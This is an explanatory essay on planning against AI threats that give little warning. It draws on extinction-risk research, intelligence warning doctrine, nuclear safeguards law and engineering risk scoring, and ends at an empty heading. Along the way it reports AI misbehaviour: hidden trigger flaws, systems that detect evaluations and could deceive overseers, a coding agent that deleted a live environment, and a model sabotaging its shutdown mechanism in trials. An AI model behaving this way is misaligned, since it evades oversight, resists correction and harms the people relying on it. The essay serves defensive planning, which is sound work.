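# Prevention and response for AI threats that give little early warning

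## What do early warning, prevention and response mean for AI threats?

People discover some harms from AI systems much sooner than others. Suppose a criminal group uses a language model, an AI system that generates text, to defraud bank customers. Victims notice missing money and complain within days, and the bank sees a pattern in the complaints and blocks the accounts involved while most of its customers have lost nothing. Now suppose a widely used model contains a hidden flaw that changes its behaviour only when it receives a particular input. Until then, the model works normally in the offices and hospitals that rely on it, so nobody has a reason to complain. When the input arrives, the model may fail everywhere at once, faster than anyone can switch it off.

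Ordinary risk management suits the fraud, because people can watch for trouble, limit the damage and fix the cause. With the hidden flaw, there is nothing to detect or respond to until the harm is under way. Some writers on catastrophic risk have concluded that such threats call for more effort beforehand and less reliance on reacting. The terms needed to judge that conclusion come partly from research on human extinction and partly from military intelligence.

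### Three layers of defence

In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) divide a catastrophe into three phases and match a layer of defence to each. In the origin phase, something begins to cause damage, and prevention can stop it. In the scaling phase, the damage grows to global size unless response holds it back. In the last phase, the endgame, a global catastrophe reaches everyone unless resilience prevents this. Resilience includes scattered populations, stored food and survivors able to rebuild.

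Those thresholds are very high because the three researchers were writing about extinction. Most AI threats fall well short of that, so the definitions below keep the same structure but use lower thresholds. *Prevention* is action that stops a harmful event from starting. *Response* is action that stops a harmful event from growing into a catastrophe once it has started. *Resilience* is the ability of a society or system to withstand a harm and recover from it. For the hidden flaw, prevention would mean finding and removing it before the trigger arrives, response would mean shutting the model down once it misbehaves, and resilience would mean a hospital that can treat patients without the model.

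The boundaries between these layers are not sharp, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit. Their response layer includes work done years ahead, such as contingency planning, if it reduces damage after the event has begun. They also separate early detection from response. Astronomers who spot an approaching asteroid, for example, have contributed to prevention.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the subject differently. It covers *loss of control*, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an AI system. Response has two steps. Containment cuts the system off from the computing, networks and power it runs on, and threat neutralisation then removes the danger before anyone lifts the containment. Recovery is a separate stage. Resilience includes measures such as manually operated equipment for rapidly shutting down energy infrastructure, which would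 count as preparation for response under the definitions above.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues apply their scheme to one AI scenario, in which unexpectedly rapid learning produces an agent that kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. They class its origin as "unseen" because the developers do not know of the danger. It scales by "leverage", meaning that the damage grows in a few very large jumps, which leaves few chances to intervene. In the endgame, the agent is deliberately trying to reach everybody. The scenario is speculative, and they allow that the growth might instead come in many quick steps. It shows how one threat can strain all three layers, and the case for prevention depends on calculating how much strengthening each layer is worth.

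### Strategic and tactical warning

Intelligence services have long distinguished tactical from strategic warning. *Strategic Warning* (Davis, 2003), a paper for the CIA's Kent Center, describes tactical warning as the effort to detect specific incidents and establish who will strike, when, where and how. Strategic warning concerns changes in the general level of danger, well before any sign of a particular incident, so that officials can decide what to prepare for. But *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook that a veteran US warning analyst first wrote in the 1970s, notes that strategic warning has no single accepted definition, and restricts tactical warning to signs that the attacking forces are already moving.

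With AI threats, *strategic warning* is evidence, before any harmful event, that a threat is becoming possible. For example, a test might show that a model has a dangerous capability. Developers can promise in advance to strengthen safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability, called a *capability threshold*. *Tactical warning* is a sign that a particular harmful event is about to begin or has begun.

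A threat can have either kind of warning without the other. On Davis's reading of the public record, intelligence agencies gave strategic warning before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and many responsible officials received and believed it. The attacks were still a tactical surprise, and the government had not taken protective measures to match the warning. The same could happen with the hidden flaw if a laboratory showed that such flaws are possible but did not know which deployed models contain one.

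Tactical warning can also come alone. Grabo gives the Hungarian revolt of 1956 as a rare case that erupted so suddenly that analysing the warning signs was much the same as following the news. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent AI example, from December 2025, at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, was meant to fix a routine bug. It deleted and rebuilt the live environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. The outage was obvious, but the only warning sign was the damage itself. The incident illustrates what Bollinger and colleagues regard as the central gap in current practice, between tests before release and monitoring of systems in use.

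Which kind matters more is open to dispute. Davis reports that some intelligence scholars argue a well-prepared government with no warning of a specific attack limits damage better than a forewarned government that has not prepared. Davis compares the prepared government to a homeowner who pays for lights, locks and an alarm without knowing when, or whether, a burglar will come. Lights deter some attempts, good locks defeat others, and an alarm makes the burglar grab something and run.

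*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies the intelligence method to AI. It keeps the distinction between an indicator, which is a behaviour that would be worrying if it appeared, and an indication, which is evidence that the behaviour has appeared. Its seven indicators include deception, self-preservation and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and its warning levels run from 0 to 5. Level 1 is strategic warning, when indications come only from research settings. By level 4 there are widespread incidents in real use and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

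Such a scale can record only what observers have noticed, so a system that hid its behaviour well would score low. Evidence of "strategic concealment" enters the scale at level 4, but observers have such evidence only once the concealment has failed. Grabo notes that in military history, signs of an attack sometimes dried up ten days or two weeks before it came. An analyst who followed only the latest reports could easily think the threat had receded when it had not.

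### A timeline from start to point of no return

Six moments matter once a harmful event is under way. The table sets them out for the two opening examples, with invented figures.

| Moment | What happens | Fraud campaign | Hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | The harmful event begins | Day 0 | Hour 0 |
| First sign | Usable evidence of it exists | Day 2 | Hour 1 |
| Discovery | Someone able to act recognises it | Day 4 | Hour 6 |
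| Decision | That person or body chooses what to do | Day 5 | Hour 10 |
| Action | The chosen measure takes effect | Day 6 | Hour 14 |
| Point of no return | No available action can prevent the serious harm any longer | Day 30 | Hour 3 |

The *detection lag* is the time from start to discovery, which is four days for the fraud and six hours for the flaw. The *response window* is the time from the first usable sign to the *point of no return*, which is 28 days for the fraud and two hours for the flaw. Response can succeed only if the time from that first sign to action fits inside the window. The bank needs only four of its 28 days. The operators of the flawed model need 13 hours but have two, so they fail even though they discovered their problem far sooner than the bank did. *Detectability* therefore means how likely a threat is to be noticed while action can still help, and a threat that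 everyone notices too late has low detectability.

These moments can come in a different order. If the first sign comes before the start, there is still time for prevention. Strategic warning comes even earlier, before there is a particular event to time. For the hidden flaw, the start is when the trigger arrives, so the months when the flaw sat unnoticed in the model count as time for prevention. If the point of no return comes before the first sign, there is no response window, and only prevention and resilience are left.

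*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College, describes a similar sequence, a four-part chain from the scholar Thomas G. Mahnken that runs from an enemy's action through collection and analysis to the people who decide. Misperception can enter at several points. Gruetzemacher's sequence is detection, verification, response and recovery. Verification, or checking that an alarm is real, falls between discovery and decision on the timeline above and can take up much of a short window.

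The point of no return can also move. Gruetzemacher uses a distinction from the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* between cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" and cases where it would be "impossible". A case becomes impossible when it passes the point of no return. Much of Gruetzemacher's argument for resilience is that engineering done in advance can turn impossible cases into extremely costly ones, in effect delaying the point of no return.

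### Bostrom's argument about final failures

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early case for acting beforehand in *Existential Risks* (2002), which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, because these happen often and leave survivors who can do better next time. With an existential disaster, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so Bostrom calls the reactive approach "unworkable". He argues instead for foresight about new types of threat and a willingness to take decisive preventive action and bear its moral and economic costs.

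How widely this argument applies depends on two assumptions, and the more obvious one is that the harm is irreversible. Bostrom separates terminal risks from endurable ones, and sets the bar for "terminal" so high that a conventional world war counts as endurable for humanity as a whole. The bank fraud falls far short of that bar, and people can go on learning from each campaign. The hidden flaw is harder to classify. It might kill many people and still leave a society able to find the cause and rebuild. Trial and error would then be possible, though with terrible losses, and the case for prevention would have to rest on how those losses compare with the effort needed to avoid them.

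The argument also assumes that someone can name the threat beforehand. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. People now know that this was physically impossible, but the worry was specific enough to raise in advance, which is not true of every danger. Bostrom includes a category for "something unforeseen" and says that it would be foolish to be confident of having anticipated all significant risks. For unseen risks, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest regular scanning for new hazards and general safety norms at institutions doing plausibly risky work. These forms of prevention need no named threat, but they are necessarily blunter than a measure aimed at a known one. Naming a threat also does not ensure that anyone stops it. Bostrom observes that the nuclear arms race happened even though people had predicted it.

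A *warning shot* is a limited incident that reveals a larger danger in time for people to act on it. The argument would be weaker for a threat that reliably produced warning shots, because people could then learn partly by trial and error. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) cautions that early warning shots of loss of control may be hard to identify. If people misread an incident, or attribute it to an ordinary bug, they learn nothing from it about the larger danger.

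### Three reasons for missing warning

A threat may give little warning because something conceals the signs. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, imagine a developer whose newest system speeds up its AI research tenfold. Tests show that the system can recognise when it is being evaluated and is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably. It generally behaves like a helpful assistant, and the evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. The scenario is fictional, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite evidence that real systems adjust their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Danger can also be concealed without a deceptive system. A flaw can be hidden without any intent, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that fear of blame makes people more careful but also gives them a motive to cover up a danger.

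An event can also give a clear sign but unfold faster than people can decide how to respond. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite research on abrupt stock-price movements driven by trading algorithms, and a later study which found that a single large order dominates most of these small crashes. They add that "fast" is relative to the means of response. Gruetzemacher expects that some loss-of-control events could happen too quickly for human decisions, and proposes automatic circuit-breakers for accidental ones. These would be comparable to the halts that stop trading on a stock exchange or the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. With such a device, people make the decision, which is the slowest step, before the event starts.

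The change may also be too gradual to stand out. Builders used asbestos widely before anyone realised that it damaged health, and people burned growing amounts of fossil fuels for many decades before they understood the effect on the climate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues judge that loss of control is more likely to emerge gradually than all at once. Bollinger and colleagues describe one way this can happen without a frontier model or any evasion. As agents prove useful, their operators check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over decisions they never meant to. No single day's change would justify an alarm, and there is no clear start from which to measure a detection lag. The evidence is in how the operators behave, so a monitor that records only what the AI system does will miss it.

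## Why would scarce warning favour prevention?

### The timing condition

Concealment, speed and gradual change all weaken response by using up the time in which it could work. Response can succeed only if its four steps fit between the start of the event and the point of no return:

time to detect + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time from start to point of no return

The answer is the same if we count from the first usable sign and compare the total with the response window, because this subtracts the same amount from both sides of the comparison.

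The bank took six of its 30 days, while the operators of the flawed model took 14 hours and had only three. If the operators had kept a team on call that could decide and act instantly, they would still have discovered the failure at hour 6, three hours too late. If a monitor had instead alerted them at the first sign, at hour 1, they would still have needed eight hours to deliberate and do the work, finishing at hour 9. Neither improvement would have been enough alone, but together they would have stopped the failure with two hours to spare. An operator who tried one upgrade at a time could easily conclude that no response could be fast enough.

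In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) ask a similar question about AI in general: can people recognise dangerous processes and act while intervention still works? They describe a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to evaluate, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens if capability grows faster than control, but that alone does not show that control has failed. If the bank's 30 days shrank to ten, it could still finish in six. The flawed model's operators, however, are in trouble even if nothing gets worse.

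### A formula for the remaining risk

Nobody knows these times exactly in advance, so a planner has to work with probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the harmful event starts, *d* the chance that someone detects it in time, and *s* the chance that response then succeeds. Response prevents the catastrophe only if detection and action both go well, which has probability *ds*. It fails with probability 1 − *ds*, so the risk of catastrophe is

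R = p(1 − ds)

An alarm counts towards *d* only if it comes in time for the remaining steps. A faster response therefore raises *d* even if the monitors stay the same, because later alarms can still be acted on in time.

In this example, which uses invented figures, two threats each have a 10% chance of starting, and a response works 80% of the time when the alarm comes early enough. People detect the visible threat in time in 90% of cases, but the silent one in only 5%.

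| | Visible threat (d = 0.9) | Silent threat (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at the outset | 0.028 | 0.096 |
| Reduction from raising s to 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| Reduction from halving p | 0.014 | 0.048 |
| Reduction from raising d to 0.5 | already higher | 0.036 |

Improving the response does 18 times as much good against the visible threat as against the silent one. Even an excellent emergency team can do little about the silent threat, because the alarm reaches it in time in only one event out of twenty. Halving the chance of the event, however, does more than three times as much good against the silent threat as against the visible one. This is the basic argument for prevention when warning is scarce.

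Scarce warning raises the value of prevention, and it also leaves more to gain from improving detection. One extra percentage point of *d* removes 0.0008 of risk from either threat, but perfect detection would remove 0.076 from the silent threat and only 0.008 from the visible one.

Prevention is the better choice only when it costs less than improved detection for the same reduction in risk. Halving *p* removes a third more risk from the silent threat than raising *d* to 0.5, but if it also costs twice as much, detection removes more risk for the same money.

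The choice of measures then depends on why *d* is low, but the formula includes only its value. If nobody has looked for warning signs, the first monitor may be cheap and effective. If a system can recognise its tests and behave well during them, or if the damage is complete before any monitor could raise an alarm, extra spending on monitors may barely raise *d*.

The comparison does not depend on knowing *p*, which helps somewhat because *p* is very uncertain for many AI threats. If the silent threat had a 1% chance of starting instead of 10%, every figure in its column would be a tenth as large and the order would be the same. The planner still needs estimates of *d* and *s*, and of what it would cost to change them. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give detectability scores or a probability of extinction, saying that their analysis is conceptual.

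The formula also ignores the harm from contained events. If a contained event does a tenth as much damage as a catastrophe, halving *p* for the visible threat is worth about a quarter more than the table shows, because response usually contains that threat. For the silent threat, the correction is under 1%, because response hardly ever contains it. There are good reasons to prevent visible harms too, even where response is reliable.

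### Equal proportional cuts

A result from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues seems to count against any general preference for prevention. They calculate the probability that a risk causes extinction by multiplying three chances: that it causes a catastrophe, that the catastrophe becomes global, and that the global catastrophe kills everyone or prevents recovery. Halving any one of these chances halves the probability of extinction. They advise planners to ask which chance they can halve the most times, because comparing absolute changes would mislead.

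The same holds for the simpler formula, whose two factors are *p* and 1 − *ds*. For the silent threat, halving either one removes 0.048. Prevention has no built-in advantage, so the better choice depends on how hard each factor is to halve.

For the silent threat, response fails 96% of the time. Halving that rate without improving the response would require raising *d* from 0.05 to 0.65. Improving the response alone could not halve it, because even a perfect response would fail 95% of the time. For the visible threat, response fails 28% of the time, and raising *s* from 0.8 to about 0.96 would halve that. Several rounds of drills might be enough to do this, but raising timely detection from 1 event in 20 to 13 in 20 would probably require a new way of detecting the threat.

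Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect this pattern. They write that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. If a large asteroid hits the Earth and causes a catastrophe, that catastrophe will very probably become global, and it is unclear what anybody could do to stop that. They would therefore spend nothing on "futile responses" and put the resources into prevention, by deflecting asteroids, and resilience, by securing food production. Giving up on response thus does not mean relying on prevention alone. Prevention also depends on warning here, because nobody can deflect an asteroid without first finding it.

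Returns also diminish within each layer. Once planners have taken the cheap opportunities in one layer, further spending may do as much good in another, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should cover all three. A small budget may run out while one layer still offers the best value. For a silent threat, the best use of that budget could be prevention or a first basic monitor.

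They leave out interactions between layers. Traffic restrictions in a pandemic, for example, might slow research on a treatment but also hinder a malicious group. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both control beforehand and recovery afterwards. A planner who considered each layer separately would miss that one investment could improve both and that one failure could weaken both.

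### What economics adds

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, the economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguished reducing the chance of a loss, which they called self-protection, from reducing its size, which they called self-insurance. A good lock is an example of self-protection, and a sprinkler system is an example of self-insurance. Prevention is therefore a form of self-protection, while response and resilience are forms of self-insurance because they limit the damage from something that has already gone wrong.

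People who fear a disaster more should not necessarily spend more on preventing it, as Ehrlich and Becker's distinction between reducing the chance of a loss and reducing its size helps to show. Suppose a firm worth 100 has a 10% chance of losing 60, and can spend 3 on halving either the chance or the loss. Both choices leave the firm worth 94 on average. If it halves the chance and the loss happens anyway, it is left with 37, which is less than the 40 it would have had if it had spent nothing. If it halves the loss, it is left with at least 67, so a cautious owner should choose that option.

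That advantage disappears if reducing the damage depends on a warning. Suppose the measure works only when somebody notices the problem in time, which happens in one case out of twenty. The 3 spent on it then saves 0.15 on average, while prevention still saves 3. A measure that needs no warning, such as a second site that can take over the work, keeps its advantage. Scarce warning therefore weakens the case for response much more than the case for resilience. Prevention is the only option where no measure could reduce the loss.

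*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development cannot be undone. It finds that if better information will arrive later, a decision based only on today's average estimates gives too little weight to keeping the option open. Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, also from 1974, independently reaches a similar result.

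A developer faces this kind of choice when it considers publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because it cannot recall them once other people have copies. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being harmless, and publishing it brings a benefit of 10 if it is harmless and a loss of 60 if it is not. Publishing now would bring an average gain of 3. But if waiting a year would reduce the benefit to 8 and show for certain whether the model is harmful, the developer could publish only a harmless model, and its average gain would rise to 7.2. If it could instead keep the model on its own servers, and withdraw a harmful one after a loss of only 5, releasing it immediately would bring an average gain of 8.5, which is better than waiting.

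Waiting is valuable only for what the developer learns. Waiting a year to test the model would beat immediate publication only if the tests had more than a 30% chance of revealing a harmful model. If they had no chance, the developer would lose part of the benefit and then publish the same dangerous model a year later. Delay therefore works well against threats that strike without tactical warning but show up in tests, and poorly against threats that tests also miss. Unless someone finds a better test, the developer can only accept the risk from those hidden threats or give up the benefit for good.

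### Timely warning in nuclear law

Governments have already built a nuclear fuel policy around the problem of scarce warning. Power reactors create plutonium in their fuel as they run. Reprocessing separates the plutonium from the used fuel, and it can then be used in new fuel or in a bomb. A government that held separated plutonium for peaceful purposes could secretly divert it to weapons, and might then need very little time to finish a bomb.

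In the 1970s, American agreements generally required US consent before another country reprocessed fuel that the United States had supplied. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (Greenberg, 2019) cites a contemporary account in which officials gave that consent "almost as a matter of course". The *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (U.S. Congress) set a stricter test. For reprocessing in new plants, the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of State both had to judge that approval would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. They had to give "foremost consideration" to whether the United States would receive "timely warning" if the other country diverted material, "well in advance" of the point when that country could make a nuclear explosive from it.

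The words "well in advance" add a safety margin to the timing condition, leaving time for the later steps. Another section of the Act lists those steps, committing the United States to work for timely detection of a possible diversion, timely circulation of the information, and timely use of agreed procedures in response. Senator John Glenn, one of the main sponsors, said that no part of the bill mattered more for preventing proliferation than writing the timely-warning standard into law.

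Timely warning was the most important factor in the test, but not the only one. The Secretary of Energy only had to "attempt to ensure" comparable conditions for plants that had already reprocessed power-reactor fuel. The Act also states that it is not intended to prohibit foreign reprocessing permanently or unconditionally.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites, takes a similar approach. It estimates how long a government would need to turn each type of nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb, which it calls the conversion time. According to the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary, the time to detect a diversion of material should roughly match the conversion time. The agency also sets detection goals, which determine how often inspectors visit.

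| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of these | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The 2022 edition of the IAEA glossary gives the same conversion times. These apply to a government that has already built every facility it needs, tested the processes and assembled the non-nuclear parts, so a less prepared government would take longer. They also exclude the time needed to transport the material and put the weapon together.

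For irradiated fuel and low-enriched uranium, the goals match the upper end of the conversion times. For metal, the one-month goal is much longer than the conversion time, so inspectors who met it could still discover a diversion about three weeks after the parts were finished. If a diversion happened at a random moment between monthly inspections, the next inspection would fall within ten days only about a third of the time. Even if each inspection had a 90% chance of finding missing material, which the 2001 glossary treats as "high", the chance of detection in time would be about 30%.

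### The argument for denying access

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a draft conference paper by Cochran (2005), calls this mismatch "puzzling". Cochran checked the conversion time for metal against the history of the Hiroshima bomb. From shipping and production dates, he estimated that Los Alamos made the last of the bomb's uranium parts in nine days or less, which fits the IAEA's figure of 7 to 10 days. He faulted the goal instead, and noted that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than even the goal required.

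More frequent inspections would not have satisfied Cochran. After a detection, IAEA staff have to report to the agency's board, the board has to report to the UN Security Council, and governments then have to apply enough diplomatic pressure to stop the programme. Cochran argued that neither ten days nor a month was long enough for all this, so even immediate detection could fail the timing condition. He concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold enough of this material for a bomb, and should not have enrichment plants or reprocess fuel on any scale.

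Denying access works partly by adding delay, which makes detection more useful. A country with separated plutonium is days or weeks from having bomb parts, but one with only used fuel must separate the plutonium first. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study's estimate that even a crude plant for this would take four to six months to build. The ban on such plants also gives inspectors an earlier sign, because building or possessing one is itself a violation. They no longer have to wait for material to go missing.

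Prevention still needs some detection to work. Cochran himself believed that a government could easily hide a small enrichment plant, and a ban on declared plants does not remove hidden ones. But he argued that a permitted plant gives cover for buying the parts of a secret one. A ban also hurts countries that want the fuel but would never have built a bomb. In exchange, Congress proposed international guarantees of fuel supply in the 1978 Act, and told the President to seek terms that limited them to countries that built no new enrichment or reprocessing plants.

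Another objection is that inspection can deter diversion even if it would detect an attempt too late to stop it, because a government that expects to be caught may not try. The 2022 IAEA glossary calls this deterrent effect "essentially non-quantifiable" but says it should grow with the agency's ability to detect diversion. The risk formula omits this effect because it treats *p* and *d* as independent. If raising *d* to 0.5 for the silent threat also deterred a fifth of attempts, the remaining risk would be 0.048, the same as if *p* were halved instead. Better detection may therefore be worth more than the table shows for AI threats that begin with a human choice, such as deliberate misuse, but not for accidental flaws, which cannot be deterred.

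Nuclear officials also had an easier comparison to make, because they could measure both the conversion time and the detection goal in days. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that neither AI capability nor people's control over it has an agreed measure, so the gap between them can help organise questions but cannot yet serve as a legal threshold.

The American rule was hard to keep up even with measurable warning times. Greenberg argues that between 1978 and 1996 the executive branch dismantled the limits on reprocessing by giving some partners, notably Japan and the European nuclear community Euratom, consent far in advance instead of case by case. He doubts this was lawful, though he expects that courts would not overturn it. He objects that the Act requires a judgment on whether approval would increase the risk beyond the level at the time of the request. He thinks no agency can make that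 judgment for reprocessing 10, 20 or 30 years later, because technology and political conditions will have changed, and with them the time a government would need to make a bomb.

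## How are detectability and response time assessed?

Planners have no figures like the nuclear inspectors' for AI threats, so to estimate *d* and *s* they have to borrow a method from another field or design a new one. Engineers who look for faults in cars and hospital procedures estimate how likely people are to notice a fault. Building security specialists assess whether anyone would notice an intruder in time to respond.

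### Scoring the difficulty of detection

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) is a way of looking for failures before they happen. Aerospace and car companies use it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the usual steps. A team from several professions maps a process on a flowchart and lists the ways each step could fail. The team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000. It deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

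A high detection score means people will probably miss the failure. The table applies the method to the bank fraud and the hidden model flaw. The scores are invented, and the verbal labels come from a version of the scales in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of fairness in testing.

| | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product of all three | Product without detection |
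|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fraud | 4 (minor) | 9 (very high) | 3 (high chance of detection) | 108 | 36 |
| Hidden flaw | 9 (serious) | 2 (remote) | 9 (remote chance of detection) | 162 | 18 |

The fraud scores twice as high as the flaw on severity and occurrence alone. The flaw ranks first once these totals are multiplied by the detection scores, which are three for the fraud and nine for the flaw.

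That result depends on how the team defines "detection". Shebl and colleagues ask how likely people are to detect the failure if it occurs, with no time limit. Once the trigger had arrived, the flawed model's users could hardly overlook its failure. A team that took the question literally might give the flaw a detection score of 1 and a total of 18, far below the fraud. The 9 in the table is correct only if detection means timely detection. Anyone scoring AI threats this way would need to include that condition in the scale.

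### Problems with multiplying the scores

The three scales are ordinal, so they rank failures without showing how far apart they are. Shebl and colleagues' hospital teams used a scale on which a probability score of 5 meant one occurrence every six months, 8 meant one a month, and 9 meant one every three to four days. A failure that moves from 8 to 9 becomes about eight times as frequent, but its risk priority number rises by only an eighth. Shebl and colleagues conclude that multiplying such scores is mathematically flawed.

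They also report four objections from an earlier critic, Bowles. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. Many different failures share a number. For example, 24 combinations of scores give 60, and they need not be equally dangerous. The same change in one score can have very different effects. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to a failure scored 3 × 8 × 8 but only 24 to one scored 8 × 3 × 8, although both started at 192. Finally, the numbers do not show what a reduction on one scale is worth compared with a reduction on another, so a team also needs information about costs to choose between fixes.

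The hidden flaw's score is sensitive to small changes in this way. If one expert rated its occurrence 1 instead of 2, its total would fall from 162 to 81 and the fraud would rank first again. The order of the two threats would then depend on a one-point disagreement about an event nobody has seen.

Shebl and colleagues also compared FMEA results with three years of incident reports. The results came from two hospital teams that analysed the use of two antibiotics in 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of kinds that the teams had listed. Neither team had listed missed doses, which accounted for seven of the other nine. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to recur at least monthly, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams' severity and probability scores did not correlate significantly with the staff's ratings.

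The comparison used only 22 reports and left out the detection score. Incident reports would be a poor check on that score anyway, because they include only failures that someone noticed and chose to report. A database of AI incidents would have the same problem.

The car industry has since stopped multiplying the three scores. In June 2019, AIAG (2019), a North American industry group, and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with action-priority tables. A team looks up its combination of scores to find how urgently it should act. Quality Digest (2020) explains that the tables give most weight to severity, then to occurrence, and least to detection. It compares a failure scored 10 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 3 for detection with one scored 3, 8 and 10. Both have a risk priority number of 240, but the few faulty parts that escape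 inspection in the first case can kill a customer, while those that escape in the second cause minor annoyance. Even under the old method, teams had to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

Either the old exception or the new weighting would flag the hidden flaw for its severity of 9, so a team no longer needs the detection score to notice it. Detection matters more when a team has to rank several threats that could all kill many people. Even then it comes after occurrence, which may be the score with the least evidence behind it when an AI threat has no precedent. The tables also depend on judgement, because a committee decided what each combination of scores deserves. Sienicki and Sienicki call their study of AI a failure-mode analysis, but they give no scores and state that it does not follow the standard engineering method.

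### The last useful alarm

Unlike FMEA, physical security assessment sets a time limit for detection. In Matter's course notes on protecting nuclear sites, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), an alarm counts only if it leaves the guards enough time to arrive before the intruder finishes. The *critical detection point* is the last point on the intruder's path where an alarm would still leave enough time.

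Analysts count backwards from the end of an intruder's path to find the last point at which an alarm still gives guards enough time to respond. In an example from Oak Ridge National Laboratory's training slides, *Vulnerability to Intrusion System Analysis (VISA) Methodology*, the guards need 100 seconds. The last three stages of the path take 10, 30 and 10 seconds, so an alarm at the start of those stages leaves only 50. The stage before them takes 60 seconds, so an alarm at its start leaves 110 seconds, ten more than the guards need. An alarm at the start of any later stage is too late.

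The *probability of interruption* is the chance that at least one sensor detects the intruder at or before the critical detection point. If the sensors work independently, and *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are their chances of detecting the intruder, it is

P(interruption) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

Suppose that two sensors placed before the last point at which an alarm leaves time to respond detect 50% and 60% of intruders. A third sensor beyond that point detects 95%. The chance of interruption is 1 − (0.5 × 0.4), or 80%. The chance that at least one sensor raises an alarm is 99%, but in 19% of intrusions the only alarm comes too late. A manager could therefore truthfully report 99% detection even though one intruder in five was not interrupted.

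Replacing the third sensor with a perfect one would not help. Faster guards, or a stronger door that delayed the intruder for longer, could move the critical detection point past the third sensor. The chance of interruption would then rise to 99% with the same sensors.

Matter's course multiplies the probability that guards interrupt an intruder by the probability that they then overcome the intruder. This product has the same form as *ds* in the risk formula, with interruption in place of timely detection (*d*) and the guards' success in place of *s*. The calculation can therefore give *d* a value if someone can measure the delays.

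The two examples from the timeline show how far apart the critical points can be. The bank takes two days to get from discovery to action and has until day 30, so an alarm is useful until day 28. The operators of the flawed model take eight hours and have until hour 3, so their last useful alarm would have to come five hours before the trigger arrives. Monitors that look for misbehaviour after the trigger would all raise the alarm too late. Unless the operators can shorten their response time enough, they have to rely on prevention.

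A sensor can also set off an alarm that nobody interprets correctly. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) introduced a version of the calculation simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. It covers the assessment and communication of alarms as well as detection, delay and response. If guards correctly interpreted only 80% of alarms, the first two sensors would have effective detection probabilities of 40% and 48%, and the chance of interruption would fall from 80% to about 69%. Alerts from AI systems also need interpretation, and the person reading them may have to decide whether an agent's odd behaviour is an ordinary bug.

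People who teach these calculations are cautious about them. ORNL warns that the numbers "can falsely imply greater accuracy than available data supports" and offers a version that uses ratings from very low to very high. Matter's notes describe the classroom method for calculating a whole system's effectiveness as "now-discredited", and say that analysts in practice use simulations and exercises in which one team attacks and another defends. AI companies could copy part of this by timing how long their staff take from an alert to a completed shutdown. But a site's overall rating is that of its weakest path, so analysts have to consider every path. They can do this for a building because it has a limited number of doors and walls, but nobody has a similar list for a general-purpose model.

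An AI agent working inside a company also resembles a dishonest employee more than a burglar. Matter calls the insider a "formidable" adversary because employees have knowledge, access and authority that let them bypass some protections. The course assesses insiders by hand with worksheets instead of its computer models. ORNL usually rates non-violent insiders only on detection and assessment, because it assumes they stop when confronted. That assumption may not hold for AI agents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. In later tests, clearer instructions made sabotage less common but did not stop it in every model.

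### Why most alarms about rare events are false

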